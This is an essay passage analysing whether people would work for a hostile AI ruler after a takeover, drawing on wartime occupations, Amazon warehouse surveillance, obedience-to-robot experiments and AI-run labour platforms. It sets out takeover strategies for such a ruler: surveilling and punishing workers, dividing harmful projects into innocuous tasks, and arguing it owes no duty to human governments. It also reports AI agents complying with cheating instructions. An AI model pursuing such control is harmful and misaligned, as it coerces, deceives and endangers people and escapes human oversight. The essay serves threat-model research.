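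Surveillance would make the most difference where punishment used to be rare. An operator facing the same odds of punishment as the Dutch railway strikers would have an expected loss of only a third of a point, and an AI that could identify and punish every striker would raise it to the full 10. Better surveillance would matter less to an operator who already faces an 80 percent chance of punishment, since her expected loss would rise only from 8 to 10. In both cases the AI must be willing to lose the people it punishes, because killing a rebellious turbine fitter also leaves the turbine without a fitter.

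Withheld effort is harder to detect than rebellion. Amazon's warehouses track their workers very closely, and Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, spent two years studying how the workers respond. They interviewed 16 of them and followed their online communities. Handheld scanners measure the time between one item and the next. One worker said that more than two hours of unexplained inactivity meant instant dismissal. Workers still found ways to fool the system:

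- A worker with a spread-out route logged out of the scanner, waited five minutes for the system to give the route to someone else, and logged in again to get a better one.
- Another printed copies of the barcodes and scanned them all in one place, instead of walking to each shelf to scan.
- A third scanned one book ten times and then shelved ten identical copies together.
- Friends at neighboring stations scanned items for each other to cover short absences.

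Most of these tricks made workers look faster or gave them a longer break, and some may have saved Amazon time, so they are poor evidence about sabotage. But they show that a system's records can differ from what people do. An AI that understood video would probably notice the printed barcodes.

An AI ruler would find it harder to monitor jobs that leave little to measure. Amazon's scanners could not track people who restocked stations, and a worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand to avoid being recorded as idle. Maintenance at a power station is more like these jobs than like moving books. A camera that shows a fitter examining a bearing for 40 minutes can't show whether she has noticed a crack and decided not to mention it.

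Even an accurate system would accuse many innocent people if few workers were working badly on purpose. Suppose an AI watches 100,000 workers, of whom 1,000 are doing so. It detects 90 percent of them but wrongly suspects 5 percent of the others, so it suspects 900 guilty workers and 4,950 innocent ones. If it punished them all, it would lose thousands of honest workers, and the rest would learn, much as people in occupied Poland did, that obedience did not keep them safe.

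An AI willing to take more time could accuse fewer innocent workers. If it ran a second, independent check of the same accuracy on the suspects, 810 guilty workers and about 250 innocent ones would remain. But the two checks would have to make different mistakes, because if both measure how fast people work, a worker who is slow from hunger will look guilty both times.

The surveillance system needs maintenance. If five billion smartphones last four years each, people have to make 1.25 billion a year to replace them, roughly as many as manufacturers sell now. The AI's need for new phones would not protect workers for long, because it would mainly need to watch the people it depended on. For 30 million workers it would need only 7.5 million new phones a year, and a strike at the phone factories would take years to disable the surveillance.

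Electricity is a more serious weakness. Phone masts usually have backup batteries that last only hours, so a blackout would soon leave an AI unable to watch the area. But the AI would know at once from the blackout which power station to investigate.

### Rule without soldiers

Occupying armies are made up of people, and some of them help the other side. The Danish Jews escaped largely because Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians in late September 1943 that the arrests were coming. Oskar Schindler protected his workers partly by bribing German officials. Guards also get tired and look away, and prisoners in the Donbas mines stopped working as soon as no German was watching. An AI could watch without tiring, and it would have no use for bribes like Schindler's.

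Local helpers can be dangerous to a ruler. Danmarkshistorien, a Danish history site, explains that Germany could hold Denmark with fewer resources as long as Danish authorities ran the country and kept order. By September 1944 the Germans regarded the Danish police as a potential military threat and dissolved the force. An AI with machines that could do police work would not have to trust local officers, although it might still want familiar ministries to issue its orders.

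The people who weaken a ruler can also restrain it. During the German occupations, this restraint was often very weak. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion let his men opt out of shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that between 10 and 20 percent of those assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it. The others killed about 1,500 people that day. Still, the strain on the men who did the shooting was one reason the SS turned to gas.

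Machines may provide even less restraint. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes an experiment in which people wrote instructions for human and AI agents. When the instructions called for complete cheating, the AI agents overwhelmingly cheated, while the human agents were much more likely to refuse and act honestly, even though they earned more by complying. Cheating in an experiment is very different from shooting hostages, and developers could train AI systems to refuse more often, but a hostile AI would be unlikely to choose enforcers trained that way.

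An AI that removed human supervisors would also lose information. Cheon and Erickson report that Amazon's system often recorded a broken conveyor as slow work or logged people out of their scanners. Workers then had to explain the gap to a manager, who decided whether to believe them and could correct the record. An AI could question workers directly, but workers who expect punishment have a reason to lie, and the AI might have no foreman who had seen the conveyor stop.

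*From Tool to Agent* (2026) found something similar in offices and other workplaces where AI systems assigned the work. People tended to assume that the systems' outputs were correct. When an AI took over part of the coordination, workers also had fewer chances to ask managers and colleagues questions, negotiate exceptions with them and learn the job from them. Under an occupier, such exceptions kept some people at work who might otherwise have left. Managers in the Donbas, for example, usually tolerated absences when miners went looking for food. An AI that enforced every rule might improve attendance for a few weeks but then lose miners to starvation.

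On balance, an AI ruler without soldiers should find it easier to get people to obey, because it would leak fewer secrets and have fewer sympathetic officials to shield people from it. But people might do worse work for it if nobody told it when its orders made no sense.

### Loyalty and treason

People under occupation also resented the foreign soldiers. The Danish strikes of August 1943 were partly a protest against German troops in the streets. An AI might never send anyone in a foreign uniform, and workers could receive its orders in their own language from the energy ministry.

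This difference would matter most if national feeling were the main reason people resist occupiers. The French evidence suggests it was not, since nationalists took both sides. In a preliminary finding from their database, Monteiro and Kocher report that the intensity of both German repression and French resistance in a place varied with the number of left-wing and right-wing extremists living there. They think this supports the view that much of the violence was a war among the French, in which the right used German protection to attack the left. An AI could exploit such a conflict as easily as a foreign army could.

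People also refuse to serve rulers who are not foreign. The Turin strikers defied an Italian government, and about 400,000 public employees in Myanmar walked out against their own country's army. Having no nationality would therefore not be enough to protect an AI from refusal.

Nobody knows whether people would treat service to an AI as treason. They might not, partly because a traitor has to change sides. A power-station crew might have taken its maintenance schedule from the same AI system for years before the takeover. If the schedule looked the same the next morning, going to work would not feel like joining an enemy. During the war, exiled governments in London also broadcast advice, even if vague, about what counted as helping the enemy. If an AI ruled everywhere, there would be no exiled government to give such advice.

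Collaborators in occupied France could claim to be patriots securing a good place for their country in a German Europe. People working for an AI that did not care about any human country would find that excuse harder to use. Neighbors might judge someone who volunteered to guard the AI's data center more harshly than someone who had worked for a foreign army, because the volunteer would be betraying everyone.

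Researchers could study part of this by surveying how people judge the same act, such as repairing a turbine, when someone does it for a foreign army, a military government or an AI. The answers would show what people approve of, which can be a poor guide to what they do at work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Amazon's online job platform, Mechanical Turk, in which people worked under AI or human management. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, willingness to continue or how fair they found their treatment. In a survey from the same research, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

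### Taking orders from a robot

Psychologists have tested obedience to machines using much the same methods they use to test obedience to people. None of their experiments involved a ruler known to be hostile. The participants were volunteers who trusted the researchers, could leave without losing their livelihood, and had no reason to think the machine would harm them. The experiments can still show whether people resist taking orders from a machine simply because it is a machine.

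Most of this research goes back to Stanley Milgram, an American psychologist who in the early 1960s told participants to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the other person was an actor. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of his experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. It identified eight influences on whether people continued, including how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

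Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, replaced the shocks with a boring task. Participants renamed computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000, for up to 80 minutes. When they tried to stop, the experimenter urged them on with increasingly firm phrases, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), the researchers say they first compared an actor in a lab coat with a harmless-looking robot that was 58 centimeters tall and had a childlike voice. They had expected people to ignore the robot, but nearly half obeyed it until the time ran out. About as many obeyed a disc-shaped robot and a talking computer server.

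In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a version of Milgram's electric-shock experiment in which 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor. For ethical reasons, the scale had only ten buttons and ended at 150 volts, according to Science in Poland. Two people in each group withdrew.

*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) again used a dull task, but measured how well people did it as well as whether they continued.

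| Experiment | Task | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renaming files | 86% | 46% (small humanoid), 38% (disc-shaped robot), 50% (computer server) |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues | A tedious task | 75% | 63% |

The equal rates in the shock experiment are weak evidence that people obey a robot as readily as a professor. With only 20 people in a group, a result of 90 percent fits a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, so the experiment could have missed a sizable difference between the two. The figure for human authority is at least repeatable. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten buttons in a similar procedure under human orders.

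People in the 2025 experiment worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot than under a human, which may be the most relevant result for a power station. They had nothing against the robot, so hostility cannot explain the difference. If the same held for skilled repairs, an AI would get somewhat worse work than a human supervisor would, even from people who did not mind working for it.

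An AI giving orders over a loudspeaker might have less influence than a robot in the room. Doliński has also studied the effect of the experimenter's location, with 40 people in each of four versions of the procedure. Obedience was higher when the experimenter was physically present and lower when the person receiving the shocks was in the same room. An AI could establish a physical presence by sending a robot or a human foreman. People harmed by a power station's output would usually be far from the crew, which could make refusals less likely.

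People may be less willing to follow unethical orders from an AI than from a human. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 people, who consistently followed unethical instructions less often when they came from an AI. According to a summary of the paper, this was partly because participants attributed less of a mind to the AI, and the effect also varied with their age and general tendency to comply. These experiments deserve more weight than the robot shock experiment, which had only 40 participants, although the tasks were different. But an AI could divide a harmful project into ordinary jobs, such as repairing a turbine bearing, so that few workers would receive an order they recognized as wrong.

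*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* points out that psychologists usually define obedience as giving in to a *legitimate* authority. The little robot in the file experiment had legitimacy because a university had put it in charge. An openly hostile AI would have almost none, which should make people less willing to obey than they were in the laboratory. But it could also starve or kill them, which no experimenter could threaten to do, and that should make them more willing. Because of these opposing effects, a rate of 46 or 90 percent does not predict how many people would go to work.

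### Working for software

Many people already take daily instructions from software. They are paid and can quit, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether people would work for an enemy, but it does show how being managed by software affects solidarity among workers.

Cheon and Erickson found that Amazon's warehouse workers mostly outwitted the system individually, with little evidence of collective action. Workers stood at isolated stations with devices that demanded constant attention, and they seldom exchanged advice in person, so they learned most of their tricks from online communities. The company's efforts to prevent unions and strikes may also have played a part. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay, notes that drivers still resist and support one another, but that impersonal commands often make this harder than it is under human supervisors.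 An AI ruler could isolate workers in the same way and also read their online discussions. If refusing to work requires organization, this isolation makes refusal look less likely than the high obedience rates in the laboratory do.

People also resent being managed by software, even when they keep working. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* covers five studies in which participants felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. In some of these studies, participants took live instructions and feedback from an AI manager. The evidence so far suggests that many people would dislike directed labor but do it anyway, at least for pay and for a short time, though Lee doubts that people would put up with it.

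Some people have already offered to work for AI agents. RentAHuman, a website that opened in 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, book them and pay them when they finish. The site advertised 539,000 registered workers in February, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), but its listings had offered only about 12,000 places in total, or one for every 45 people registered. Registering takes little effort, so the sign-ups are better evidence of curiosity than of commitment, but an AI seeking human workers would already have some people to approach.

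People posted most of the tasks on RentAHuman. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from a snapshot taken on 31 May, all but one of them from that site. According to labels supplied by users or the platform, humans had posted 676 of the tasks and agents or bots 72. About half of all the tasks involved doing something in the physical world, and 37 percent required a photo as proof.

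An employer with no body needs a way to check work from a distance. Of the agents' listings, 75 percent asked for physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of the humans' listings. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because the agents' listings came from only 20 account names. The study also records only what employers requested, so it doesn't show whether anyone did the work. More than half of the tasks had already been cancelled.

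### Arguments from a known enemy

An AI might persuade people to work for it without winning their loyalty, but justifying its disobedience might not be enough. Shulman told Patel that AI systems could argue that they had no duty to obey human governments they had not elected. A turbine fitter might think that argument fair and still see no reason to work for the AI.

A worker would know that the AI wanted her labor and did not care what happened to her, so she would probably discount any promise about her future. She would find it harder to dismiss a warning that the hospital would lose power if the crew walked out, because she could check that herself.
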